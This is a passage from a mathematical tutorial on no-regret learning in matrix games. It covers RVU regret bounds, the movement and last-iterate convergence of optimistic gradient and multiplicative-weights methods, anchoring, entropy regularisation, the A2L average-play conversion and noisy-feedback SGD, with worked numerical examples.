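The negative term comes from the curvature of the loss, so it vanishes in a matrix game, where expected losses are linear. The first section's alternating loss vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are the linear counterpart of the two-expert example. The learner that mixed evenly there had a regret of exactly zero, so its disagreement with each fixed action did not reduce its regret.

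## How does a regret bound become a bound on movement?

For some learners, a regret bound limits total movement, and for a few of those a small step also means a small gap. The second property matters because small steps alone don't bring a pair of strategies to equilibrium, as the slow circle in the last section showed. The proof of the bound on movement uses an inequality that bounds a learner's regret by how much its losses changed, minus a term for how much its own strategy moved.

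### The RVU inequality

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, called the inequality *regret bounded by variation in utilities*, or RVU. (Utilities are losses with the sign reversed.) A learner has this property if, for any sequence of loss vectors,

Regret(T) ≤ α + β·Σₜ ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖∞² − γ·Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖₁²,

where α, β and γ are positive constants that don't depend on T, and β is at most γ. The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. Shifting a probability of 0.1 from one action to another therefore counts as a step of 0.2. In this section a player's movement is the last sum in the inequality, and total movement adds up both players' sums. In the units of the last section, total movement is at most half as large.

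For OMWU the constants are α = (ln d)/η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η). With two actions and η = 0.1 they are about 6.9, 0.1 and 2.5, so the bound subtracts 25 times as much for the learner's own movement as it adds for an equal change in its losses. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash…* (2022) calls the name RVU unfortunate because it leaves out the γ term, which suggests that a learner's regret can fall a long way when its strategy changes quickly.

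Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, had already proved a bound of this kind for optimistic mirror descent. Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Anthony Kim had asked in 2011 whether a simple uncoupled method could bring the average pair to equilibrium at a rate close to 1/T and still keep regret of order √T against any opponent. Rakhlin and Sridharan found such a method, and noticed that the negative terms in one player's regret bound cancel the positive terms in the other's. Syrgkanis and colleagues turned this into a property that each algorithm has by itself, and proved it for optimistic FTRL, which includes OMWU. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) starts its main proof from a version of the inequality in which the error of each player's guess replaces the change in losses.

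### Where the negative term comes from

OMWU chooses its strategy by minimising a function that curves upwards. Let R be the negative entropy and Lₜ the sum of the first t loss vectors, as before. The proof uses two functions.

- Fₜ(x) = ⟨Lₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ₋₁, x⟩ + R(x)/η. Its minimiser is xₜ, the strategy the learner plays.
- Gₜ(x) = ⟨Lₜ, x⟩ + R(x)/η. Its minimiser, gₜ, is what the learner would have played if it had known ℓₜ in advance.

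Because R curves upwards, a strategy at distance r from the minimiser has a value at least r²/(2η) higher than the minimum. This gives the negative term in the inequality.

1. Since gₜ₋₁ minimises Gₜ₋₁, we have Gₜ₋₁(gₜ₋₁) ≤ Gₜ₋₁(xₜ) − ‖xₜ − gₜ₋₁‖₁²/(2η).
2. Since xₜ minimises Fₜ, we have Fₜ(xₜ) ≤ Fₜ(gₜ) − ‖xₜ − gₜ‖₁²/(2η).
3. Fₜ differs from Gₜ₋₁ only by the guess ℓₜ₋₁, and from Gₜ only by the error of that guess. Combining steps 1 and 2 gives

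 ⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩ ≤ Gₜ(gₜ) − Gₜ₋₁(gₜ₋₁) + ⟨ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, xₜ − gₜ⟩ − (‖xₜ − gₜ₋₁‖₁² + ‖xₜ − gₜ‖₁²)/(2η).

4. Sum over the rounds. The G terms cancel except for the first and the last, which together are at most the best action's total loss plus (ln d)/η. This gives α.
5. The strategies xₜ and gₜ minimise functions that differ only by ⟨ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, x⟩, so they are at most η‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖∞ apart. The product in step 3 is then at most η‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖∞², which gives β.
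6. To get from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ, go through gₜ₋₁. The square of the whole distance is at most twice the sum of the squares of the two parts, so the squares in step 3 add up to at least 1/(4η) times the learner's movement. This gives γ.

Ordinary MWU also has a negative term, but it does not use a prediction of the next loss vector. Its positive sum therefore contains ℓₜ instead of ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, and can grow in proportion to T even if the opponent's strategy never changes.

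### Adding the two players' inequalities

In a zero-sum game, the row player's loss vector is Ayₜ, so it changes only when the column player moves. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) uses this to bound the movement of both players. For two OMWU learners with d actions each and the same step size, the argument has four steps.

1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no entry of Ayₜ − Ayₜ₋₁ exceeds ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖₁ in size. The same holds with the players exchanged.
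2. The row player's regret is therefore at most (ln d)/η + η·(column's movement) − (row's movement)/(4η). The column player's bound is the mirror image.
3. Adding the two gives

 sum of regrets ≤ (2 ln d)/η − (1/(4η) − η)·(total movement).

4. By the average-iterate theorem, the sum of the regrets is T times the gap of the average pair, so it can't be negative. For any η below ½, rearranging gives

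 total movement ≤ 8 ln d / (1 − 4η²).

The number of rounds does not appear in the result, so the bound holds forever. (Step 4 can fail in other kinds of game, where the regrets may sum to less than zero.)

With two actions and η = 0.1, total movement is at most about 5.8. At least one of the first 10,000 rounds must therefore have a squared step of at most 0.00058, or a step of at most about 0.024. Neither player shifts more than about 0.012 of probability in that round. At least one of the first million rounds has a step of at most 0.0024. These figures assume that the players see the losses of their starting strategies before round 1, as Anagnostides and colleagues arrange. Otherwise, the first round adds less than 0.1 to the bound.

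The bound in step 1 is slightly loose. The changes in the column player's probabilities add up to zero, so the losses can change by only half as much as stated. Using the tighter bound would lower 5.8 to 5.6 and allow any step size below 1.

The same inequalities also imply that OMWU's average pair converges quickly. With η = ½, the movement term in step 3 is zero, so the regrets sum to at most 4 ln d. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bounds the average pair's gap by 0.0009, compared with 0.021 for MWU.

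Each player's own regret is also bounded, which doesn't follow from the bound on the sum alone. With two actions and η = 0.1, putting the movement bound back into step 2 shows that each player's regret is at most 6.9 + 0.1 × 5.8, or about 7.5, for any number of rounds. MWU's bound for 10,000 rounds is about 59.

An opponent who doesn't cooperate can make the loss vectors change sharply in every round, and the constant bound then no longer holds. Syrgkanis and colleagues have the learner track the total change in its losses. Whenever the total exceeds an allowance, the learner doubles the allowance and adjusts its step size. This keeps the regret at order √T against any opponent, up to logarithmic factors.

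The two players don't need the same step size or even the same algorithm, because the proof uses only the two inequalities. If both run OMWU, with step sizes η and η′, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones whenever ηη′ is below ¼. For example, total movement stays bounded if one player uses a step size of 1 and the other uses 0.2.

### From a small step to a small gap

Two OGDA players can't follow the slow circle, because the length of their steps depends on the gap.

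It helps to write OGDA with two points. The player keeps a base point x̂ and plays a strategy x near it:

xₜ = Π(x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ₋₁), x̂ₜ = Π(x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ).

The first step uses the last loss vector as a guess, and the second replaces the guess with the real one. In matching pennies, as long as both base points stay strictly between 0 and 1, the second step moves the row player's base chance of heads by η|qₜ − ½| and the column player's by η|pₜ − ½|. These moves add up to η times the gap of the pair just played. With η = 0.1, if each base chance moves by 0.001, the gap is 0.02. If a player's base chance of heads stays at 1, that player has nothing to gain by moving toward tails.

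For more actions, the proof uses a property of projection. The point x̂ₜ is the probability vector nearest to x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ, so for every strategy x,

⟨x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ − x̂ₜ, x − x̂ₜ⟩ ≤ 0.

Two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart in ordinary distance. Rearranging therefore gives

⟨ℓₜ, x̂ₜ − x⟩ ≤ (√2/η)·‖x̂ₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length. No reply to the opponent's strategy can beat x̂ₜ by more than √2/η times the length of the step, so a projected gradient step that barely moves is close to a best reply. The player actually plays xₜ and not x̂ₜ, but the regret bound for OGDA has negative terms for the distances between the played strategies and the base points. Adding the two players' inequalities bounds those distances too.

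In matching pennies with η = ¼, the squared gaps of all rounds add up to at most about 610 by this argument. The best of the first 10,000 rounds therefore has a gap of at most √(610/10,000), or about 0.25, and the best of the first million has a gap of at most about 0.025. The constants are crude, but the bound shrinks like 1/√T.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove this rate for optimistic mirror descent with a smooth penalty, such as the squared length. Smooth means that the gradient changes between any two points by at most a constant times the distance between the points. For any ε, on the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough for at least one of the pairs played to be an ε-equilibrium. They point out that players can stop once they reach the precision they want, though uncoupled players would have to communicate to know when that is.

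Popov bounded the movement of OGDA in 1980 without using regret, by tracking the distance to an equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

### Why the step fails for multiplicative updates

The projection inequality has a counterpart for other penalties R, in which ∇R(x̂ₜ) − ∇R(x̂ₜ₋₁) replaces x̂ₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁. With the squared-length penalty, ∇R(x) is x. With the negative entropy, the entries of ∇R(x) are ln x[i] + 1, so the change in the logarithm of every probability has to be small. When a probability goes from 0.000001 to 0.0000011, the strategy hardly moves, but the logarithm changes by about 0.1.

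Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads with probability 0.999999. The row player loses almost every round but could win almost every round by switching to tails, so the gap is nearly 1. With η = 0.1, a multiplicative update raises the row player's chance of tails from 0.000001 to about 0.0000011, while a gradient step with the same η would raise it to about 0.05.

When an action has almost no weight, its weight barely changes, however good the action is. In this example, the row player needs about 92 rounds to raise the chance of tails to 1%. Over those rounds, the gap stays above 0.98 and the total movement is about 0.00002. The bound of 5.8 would allow more than 200,000 such stretches. In the slow game described earlier, OMWU's steps are shorter than 0.0002 around round 5,000, when the gap is about 0.4.

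The negative entropy is therefore not smooth, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that their argument doesn't seem to work for it, even with distances that give more weight to changes in small probabilities. Orabona describes the same difference by saying that when OGDA slows down, it is approaching an equilibrium, but OMWU may slow down simply because it is approaching the boundary. The best-iterate rates for OMWU given earlier needed other arguments.

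### A good round can come before a worse one

For OGDA, the squared gaps have a finite sum, so the gap goes to zero. As with bounded dynamic regret, this doesn't limit how late a round with a large gap can come.

The gap can also rise after a good round. Suppose two OGDA players in matching pennies start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.1. The gap is 0.1 at the start and about 0.137 eight rounds later, although the distance from equilibrium in the (p, q) plane has fallen from 0.1 to 0.097. The players spiral inwards, and the gap is larger when both are biased than when only one is.

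For OMWU, the movement bound proves that the steps shrink to zero, but not that the gap is small in any round. Orabona proves that OMWU's last iterate converges in every zero-sum matrix game for a small enough constant step size, but the proof needs a separate argument about the boundary and gives no rate. Even for OGDA, bounding the gap in round T requires either a quantity that can't grow from one round to the next or a further property of the game, like the one that *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020) establishes for all matrix games.

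## How can the last round itself be controlled?

For OGDA, bounded movement guarantees at least one good round, but later rounds may be worse. With full feedback, researchers have found four main ways to obtain a guarantee for the current pair of strategies. They can find a quantity that never increases, use the geometry of matrix games, add a term to the update that pulls the strategies toward a reference point, or have each player play the average of its past strategies.

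### OGDA spirals inwards

On f(x, y) = xy, where GDA spirals outwards, the OGDA update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηyₜ + ηyₜ₋₁, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2ηxₜ − ηxₜ₋₁.

This is a GDA step plus a correction of −η(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) in x and +η(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) in y. The correction is the last move rotated by 90 degrees and multiplied by η. The last move ran along the circle and had a length of about η times the distance from equilibrium, so the correction points at the equilibrium and has a length of about η² times that distance.

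In each round, the GDA step increases the squared distance by a fraction η², and the correction reduces it by a fraction of about 2η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance therefore shrinks by about 1% per round under OGDA, while it grows by 1% under GDA. Starting from a distance of 1, OGDA is about 0.006 away after 1,000 rounds and GDA is about 145 away.

### A measure that never rises

Suppose a non-negative measure of error adds up to at most C over T rounds. Its smallest value is then at most C/T. If the error also never increases from one round to the next, it is smallest in round T, so the same bound holds for the last round.

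OGDA's squared gaps add up to a constant, which would finish the proof if the gap never rose. But in the earlier run of matching pennies, it rose from 0.1 to 0.137 in eight rounds. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) gives numerical examples in which the gap, the step length and several other standard measures all rise. It also identifies a measure that doesn't rise, the *tangent residual*.

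Let z = (x, y), and let F(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx) be the stacked loss vectors of the two players. The players want to move in the direction −F(z), but the limits on probabilities block part of that move. The tangent residual r(z) is the length of the part that remains. In matching pennies, while both players mix, r is √2 times the distance from equilibrium in the (p, q) plane. In the eight-round run, that distance fell while the gap rose. If the row player shows heads with certainty and heads has the lower loss, the row player contributes nothing to r.

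A small residual implies a small gap. Let c be the blocked part of the move −F(z). The remaining part is −F(z) − c, so r(z) is the length of F(z) + c. For any other pair z′, ⟨c, z − z′⟩ is at least zero, so

⟨F(z), z − z′⟩ ≤ ⟨F(z) + c, z − z′⟩ ≤ r(z)·‖z − z′‖₂.

The duality gap is the largest value of the left side over all z′. Any two strategy pairs are at most 2 apart, so the gap is at most 2r(z).

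When the players face no constraints, there is a short proof that the residual doesn't rise under *extragradient*, an older method related to OGDA. Each round, extragradient takes a trial step, evaluates F there, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using that value. Let f₀, f½ and f₁ be the values of F at the round's starting point, trial point and end point.

1. In a zero-sum game, ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ is never negative. (Games with this property are called *monotone*.) The real step is −ηf½, so ⟨f₁ − f₀, f½⟩ ≤ 0.
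2. Let L be the most that F can change per unit of distance. The trial point and the end point are η‖f½ − f₀‖ apart, so if ηL is below 1, ‖f½ − f₁‖ ≤ ‖f½ − f₀‖.
3. Squaring the second inequality and rearranging gives ‖f₁‖² ≤ ‖f₀‖² + 2⟨f½, f₁ − f₀⟩, and the last term is at most zero by the first inequality.

Without constraints, the length of F is the tangent residual, so the residual can't rise.

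For constrained problems, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng used a computer to search for a proof. The program tries to write the decrease in the squared residual, plus nonnegative multiples of quantities known to be at most zero, as a sum of squares. If it succeeds, the residual can't increase, because a sum of squares is never negative. Their first proof used an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, and they later found a much simpler one.

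They couldn't show that the residual itself never rises under OGDA, so they had the program search over combinations of several candidate measures. It returned the squared residual at the base point plus the squared difference between F at the base point and F at the point played. This sum never rises if η is below 1/(2L), so OGDA's last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T in every game of a given size. For matching pennies with η = ¼, their bound for the base pair is about 18.5/√T, or 0.19 after 10,000 rounds. Actual play converges much faster than this bound, with the squared distance from equilibrium falling by about 7% per round.

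Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) had already proved the 1/√T rate for OGDA without constraints in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*. They allow their measure to rise after a good round, but by a factor of at most 1 + O(1/T) per round, so over T rounds it grows by at most a constant factor.

Extragradient converges at the same rate, but it isn't a low-regret learner. Players running it in a repeated game have to play their trial points on alternate rounds, and Golowich and colleagues show that an adversary can then make the regret grow in proportion to T.

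### Why OGDA can't beat 1/√T in every game

The limit comes from games with small stakes. Consider a version of matching pennies in which the row player loses ½ + s/2 when the coins match and ½ − s/2 when they don't, so that s = 1 gives the original game. The gap is s·(|p − ½| + |q − ½|), and OGDA behaves as in the original game with step size ηs, so the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of only (ηs)² per round.

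Suppose the number of rounds T is fixed and s = 1/(η√T). Over T rounds the squared distance falls to about (1 − 1/T)ᵀ, or 37%, of its starting value, so the distance falls only to 61%. With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the stake is s = 0.1. If the row player starts at p = 0.9 and the column player starts even, the pair ends at distance 0.24, and the gap is at least 0.024. With T = 1,000,000, the stake is 0.01 and the gap is at least 0.0024. The gap falls tenfold when T grows a hundredfold, which is the 1/√T rate. A larger step size would help in these games, but the players must choose one that is also safe when the stakes are high.

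Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for every method, including OGDA and extragradient, that computes its next point as a fixed linear combination of its last few points and the values of F there. The constant in the bound depends on the method, and the only bound they prove with the same constant for all such methods is of order 1/T.

The theorem allows the game to depend on T, and the paper points out that this matters. In any one game with a fixed stake, OGDA's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round and eventually drops far below 1/√T.

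### Linear rates and the constant they hide

A *linear* or *geometric* rate means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. Chen-Yu Wei and three colleagues proved in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* that OGDA converges at this rate in every matrix game, even when the equilibrium is not unique.

1. In each round, the squared distance from the base pair to the nearest equilibrium, plus a small correction, falls by at least 15/16 of the squared moves that OGDA makes in that round.
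2. Those moves are large whenever a player has a steep direction in which to improve.
3. In a matrix game, some direction always has a slope of at least C times the distance to the nearest equilibrium, where C > 0 depends on the game.

A pair far from equilibrium must therefore make a large move, which brings it closer. Each round removes a fixed share of the squared distance to equilibrium, about 16η²C²/81 for step sizes up to 1/(8L).

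The third fact holds because the gap in a matrix game is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Its graph looks like a bowl with flat sides, which rise from the bottom at some minimum slope. If the players instead choose from a region with a curved boundary, the bowl can be rounded at the bottom. Wei and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which OGDA's squared distance from equilibrium shrinks no faster than 1/t².

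The constant C can be tiny. Take the two-action game that made OMWU slow, with δ = 0.01. At the corner where the row player always plays top and the column player always plays right, the row player cannot gain by moving and the column player would gain only 0.01 by moving to the left, so C is at most about 0.01. With η = 0.1, the linear bound then takes more than three million rounds to halve. OGDA itself takes about a thousand rounds to leave the corner, then spirals toward the equilibrium, halving the squared distance about every 270 rounds.

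Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng note that the number of rounds before the linear bound becomes tighter than theirs may grow exponentially with the number of actions. But games with very bad constants seem to be rare. In 2024, Anagnostides and Tuomas Sandholm used *smoothed analysis*, which measures how a method performs after small random changes to its input, to explain why OGDA does well on random games.

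*The Harder Path* (2026) describes the linear rate as an improvement on the average iterate, whose gap shrinks like 1/T. That is true of any one game once T is large enough. But for a guarantee that covers all games of a given size, OGDA's average iterate does better, with a rate of 1/T compared with 1/√T for its last iterate.

Wei and colleagues also proved a linear rate for OMWU with step sizes up to 1/8, if the equilibrium is unique. The KL divergence first falls like 1/t, and the linear phase begins only once play is near the equilibrium. The constants again depend on the game, so this result is consistent with OMWU's arbitrarily slow convergence. On random games with 32 actions per player, OGDA converged faster than OMWU.

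### A multiplicative update with an aggressive trial step

OMWU is slow because its KL divergence falls in proportion to the loss variance, which can be almost zero even when the gap is large. A variant called FLBR-MWU ("forward-looking best response") makes the divergence fall in proportion to the gap. It works like extragradient, but uses a very large step size ξ for the trial step and a small step size η for the real one. Each player's trial strategy is therefore almost a best reply to the opponent's current strategy, and each player then updates against the opponent's trial strategy.

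In August 2026 Fasoulakis and colleagues gave the first convergence rates for this method. With n actions per player, the divergence falls by at least 2η² in every round in which the gap exceeds (4 ln n + 6)·η. The divergence starts at 2 ln n or less, so the gap must drop to that level within (ln n)/η² rounds. For 10 actions and a gap of 0.01, that is about 5.3 million rounds, whatever the payoffs. This bounds only the time until the gap first reaches that level. They also prove that if the equilibrium is unique, play then converges geometrically, with constants that depend on the game.

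The trial step needs a very large ξ in the first phase and ηξ below 1 in the second, so the players have to switch. In a test on rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, always using an exact best reply in the trial step left the method stuck at an accuracy of about 0.01. Fasoulakis and colleagues then had the method change to ξ = 100 whenever the gap had stopped falling for 200 rounds, and it overtook OGDA. It also beat OGDA on larger versions of rock-paper-scissors and roughly matched it on random games with 101 actions. An uncoupled player couldn't apply this rule, because it can't compute the gap.

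FLBR-MWU doesn't guarantee low regret either. Fasoulakis and colleagues give an example in matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, where the starting pair of strategies is near a corner and depends on the length of the run. In the trial rounds both players show tails, which the row player wins. In the real rounds the row player mostly shows heads against tails and loses. Always showing tails would have won nearly every round, so the row player's regret is at least 0.855T over 2T rounds.

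With exact feedback, no one yet knows whether any method converges at a geometric rate whose constants depend only on the number of actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) describes this case as otherwise well understood.

### A pull towards the starting point

Methods outside the class covered by the 1/√T lower bound can do better. One way out of it is to change the update rule over time. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, add a pull towards the starting point to both steps of OGDA:

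xₜ = Π(x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ₋₁ + (x̂₀ − x̂ₜ₋₁)/(t + 1)), x̂ₜ = Π(x̂ₜ₋₁ − ηℓₜ + (x̂₀ − x̂ₜ₋₁)/(t + 1)).

*Anchoring*, or Halpern iteration, dates from 1967. In each round it pulls the iterate part of the way back to the start, covering half the distance in round 1 and 1% in round 99. After any number of rounds T, the last iterate has a gap of order 1/T. No method that relies on gradients alone can improve on that order across all smooth monotone games.

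The game xy shows why a pull towards an arbitrary starting point speeds up convergence to a different point. In continuous time, an unanchored pair moves around a circle forever. At each time t, an anchored pair is exactly at the average of the path that the unanchored pair would have followed up to then. The distance from that average to the circle's centre shrinks like 1/t.

In the small-stakes game, this average is within 2R/(ηst) of the equilibrium after t rounds, where R is the starting distance. The gap is at most √2·s times the average's distance from the equilibrium, so the bound on the gap does not depend on the stake s. With R = 0.4, η = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most about 0.0011 for every stake, whereas plain OGDA still has a gap of at least 0.024 when s = 0.1. Anchoring is worse than plain OGDA in easy games. With s = 1, plain OGDA's gap is below 10⁻²⁰ after 10,000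 rounds, while the anchored pair is still converging like 1/t.

The pull also affects the regret, because a pull of size 1/t in the strategy is equivalent to an extra loss of size 1/(ηt). Against an adversary the learner uses a step size η of order 1/√t, so the extra loss is of order 1/√t and adds up to order √T, which is no worse than the usual regret. A slower fade would raise the regret, and a faster one could slow convergence. Each player tracks how much its own losses change and lowers its step size if they change too much, so the players don't need to know in advance whether they face each other or an adversary.

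Since the gap in round t is of order 1/t, each player's dynamic regret is of order log T, compared with √T for OGDA. Anchored extragradient also converges at a rate of 1/T, but it can still have linear regret.

### Regularisation and the fixed horizon

Another way to control the last round is to change the game. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) rewards each player for spreading probability over many actions. The row player's loss becomes xᵀAy − τH(x) + τH(y), where H is the entropy and τ sets the strength of the reward. The regularised game has a single equilibrium, even when the original has many, and in it each action's probability is proportional to exp(−loss/τ). Versions of extragradient and OMWU converge to this equilibrium at a linear rate. With the best step size, they get within ε of it in about (1/τ)·log(1/ε)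 rounds, and the number of actions enters only through logarithms.

The reward also makes a multiplicative update forget. Leaving out the optimistic part, the rule is

xₜ₊₁[i] proportional to xₜ[i]^(1−ητ)·exp(−ηℓₜ[i]).

The exponent 1 − ητ slightly reduces the weight of every past loss in each round. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, a loss counts half as much after about 6,900 rounds. OMWU never discounts old losses, which caused its slow cycles.

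However, the regularised equilibrium generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game. If the row player's two actions have losses of 0.50 and 0.51 and τ is 0.01, the regularised strategy puts 27% probability on the worse action. Since the entropy of a strategy over d actions lies between 0 and ln d, the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most 2τ ln d in the original game. To reach a gap of ε, the players can set τ = ε/(4 ln d), which leaves half of ε for the remaining distance to the regularised equilibrium. They then need on the order of 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

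The players have to choose ε, and therefore τ, before they start. If they play on after reaching the target, the gap needn't fall further. A guarantee for one planned round is weak, since players can get one by switching to the average at the end. Such a guarantee also doesn't bound dynamic regret, because it doesn't limit the gaps in earlier rounds.

Shrinking τ during the run gives a bound at every round, but the known rate is only about T^(−1/4). A more aggressive schedule halves τ at the end of each stage and makes the next stage twice as long. A published proof was meant to show that this schedule achieves a rate of about 1/T at every round. In their paper on turning average iterates into last ones, Cai and colleagues point out a gap in that proof, so the rate is proved for only some of the rounds.

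### Playing the average

The last approach leaves the low-regret learners circling. Since only their averages converge, Cai and colleagues have the players play those averages. Their procedure, A2L, takes any online learner and runs a hidden copy of it. In round t, each player does the following.

1. The hidden learner recommends a strategy xₜ, which the player doesn't play.
2. The player plays x̄ₜ, the average of x₁ to xₜ.
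3. The opponent has done the same, so the player sees the loss vector Aȳₜ, where ȳₜ is the average of the opponent's hidden strategies.
4. The hidden learner needs Ayₜ, the losses against the opponent's latest hidden strategy. Losses are linear, so t·Aȳₜ is the sum of Ay₁ to Ayₜ. Subtracting (t − 1)·Aȳₜ₋₁, which the player can compute from the previous round, leaves Ayₜ.
5. The player passes Ayₜ to the hidden learner, which computes xₜ₊₁.

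For example, suppose that in matching pennies the column player's hidden learner recommends heads with probability 0.8 in round 1 and 0.4 in round 2. The column player plays heads with probability 0.8 and then 0.6, the average of the two recommendations. The row player sees the loss vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and recovers 2·(0.6, 0.4) − (0.8, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.6). This is the loss vector the row player would have seen in round 2 if the column player had followed the recommendation of 0.4.

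The hidden learners therefore receive exactly the losses they would have received by playing each other directly, so they produce the same strategies and cycle in the same way. The pair played in round T is the average of the hidden learners' strategies up to that round. By the average-iterate theorem, its gap equals the sum of the hidden learners' regrets divided by T.

Low regret now gives last-iterate convergence because the players no longer play what the low-regret learner recommends. This holds even for the learners from the second section that repeat heads, heads, tails, tails. Their recommendations would repeat the four-round cycle forever, but the pair of strategies actually played would have a gap of at most 1/T.

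With OMWU as the hidden learner and η = ½, the regrets add up to at most 4 ln d, so the gap in round T is at most (4 ln d)/T. The gap is therefore below 0.01 from round 922 with 10 actions, and from round 5,527 with a million. With 10 actions, the gaps over the first 10,000 rounds add up to at most about 90, which bounds the two players' combined dynamic regret. The MWU bound on one player's ordinary regret over the same run was 107.

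The rates in the table apply to all matrix games with d actions per player, and each step size or regularisation strength is the one its guarantee requires.

| Learner | Gap in round T | Where the bound holds | Regret against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGDA | order 1/√T | every round | order √T |
| Anchored OGDA | order 1/T, times a power of d | every round | order √T |
| Regularised OMWU | order (log d·log T)/T | the planned last round | order √(T log T) |
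| OMWU with A2L | (4 ln d)/T | every round | order √T, after a switch |

The switch in the last row is necessary because step 4 works only if the opponent follows the same procedure. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies plays an even mixture for 9,999 rounds and then plays heads with probability 0.6. The true loss vector is (0.6, 0.4), but the player computes 10,000·(0.6, 0.4) − 9,999·(0.5, 0.5) = (1,000.5, −999.5) and passes that to the hidden learner. When everyone uses A2L, each player's regret stays within order log T, so Cai and colleagues have each player track its own regret and change to a standard learner if the regret grows beyond that.

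A2L also needs losses that are linear in the opponents' strategies, whereas OGDA and anchored OGDA work in games with curved losses. For anyone studying the last iterate to understand how people or firms behave, A2L is a poor model. By round 10,000, a player using it can shift at most a ten-thousandth of its probability per round, whatever it has just seen. Golowich and colleagues had objected to earlier guarantees because, they argued, giving new information less and less weight is economically unnatural. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng studied OGDA as a simple model of behaviour, and they recommend a faster method to anyone who only wants to solve the game.

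The subtraction in step 4 also makes A2L sensitive to small errors. In round 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the observed losses becomes an error of 10 in the recovered losses, so the method can't run unchanged when players see only sampled payoffs.

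## What does noisy feedback do to the last iterate?

Feedback noise harms the last iterate more than the average, because a single random error hardly changes an average over 10,000 rounds but directly affects the next strategy. For one learner on a fixed problem, the last iterate can still nearly match the average. For two players, noise can prevent convergence altogether, and the best possible rate depends on whether they see each other's actions.

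### One learner and a fixed function

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) applies the gradient step to a fixed convex function f, using slopes that are correct only on average. In machine learning, for example, each slope is computed from a few randomly chosen training examples.

Suppose we run gradient descent on f(x) = x²/2, and each observed slope is x plus a random error with variance 1. With a constant step size of 0.1, x keeps fluctuating. Its variance levels off at 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, so the last iterate is typically about 0.23 from the minimum, while the average of 10,000 iterates is typically about 0.01 from it. With a step size of 1/t, xₜ₊₁ is exactly minus the average of the first t errors, so after 10,000 rounds the last iterate is also typically about 0.01 from the minimum.

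Functions with corners are harder. Ohad Shamir and Tong Zhang proved in 2013 that with steps proportional to 1/√t, the last iterate's expected excess over the minimum is at most of order log T/√T, compared with order 1/√T for a suitable average of the iterates. Their proof uses regret. In the version below, the step size η is constant, the noisy slopes have a mean squared length of at most G², and Sₖ is the expected mean of f over the last k + 1 of T iterates, so S₀ is the expected value of f at the last iterate.

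1. Over n rounds, the regret of gradient descent against a point at distance D from its start is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²n/2. Treat round T − k as the start and compare with the iterate of that round. Then D is 0, and Sₖ exceeds the expected f(x_T₋ₖ) by at most ηG²/2.
2. Dropping round T − k from the mean therefore raises it by at most ηG²/(2k), so Sₖ₋₁ ≤ Sₖ + ηG²/(2k).
3. Adding these inequalities from k = 1 to T − 1 gives

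 S₀ ≤ S_T₋₁ + (ηG²/2)·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)).

The sum in brackets is about ln T + 0.58. With T = 10,000, η = 0.01, G = 1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum, the average iterate's excess is at most 0.01 and the last iterate's is at most about 0.059. The argument only works if f is the same in every round, so it doesn't apply to a game, where the opponent keeps changing the function.

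In 2019 Nicholas Harvey and colleagues constructed functions on which the last iterate's error with the standard step sizes exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of log T, even when the slopes contain no noise.

A different step-size schedule, proposed by Prateek Jain, Dheeraj Nagaraj and Praneeth Netrapalli in 2019, avoids the extra factor. It keeps the step size at order 1/√T for the first half of the run, halves it for the next quarter, halves it again for the next eighth, and so on. With k rounds left, the step size is roughly proportional to k/T. This cancels the 1/k in step 2, so the increases add up to a constant multiple of ηG² and the last iterate reaches the 1/√T rate. The schedule would be awkward for players of a repeated game, because it requires knowing T in advance and takes tiny steps at the end.

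Ashok Cutkosky's conversion, also from 2019, gives the same rate at every round. It measures the slope gₜ of f at x̄ₜ, the running average of the learner's choices w₁ to wₜ.

1. By the definition of an average, x̄ₜ − wₜ = (t − 1)(x̄ₜ₋₁ − x̄ₜ).
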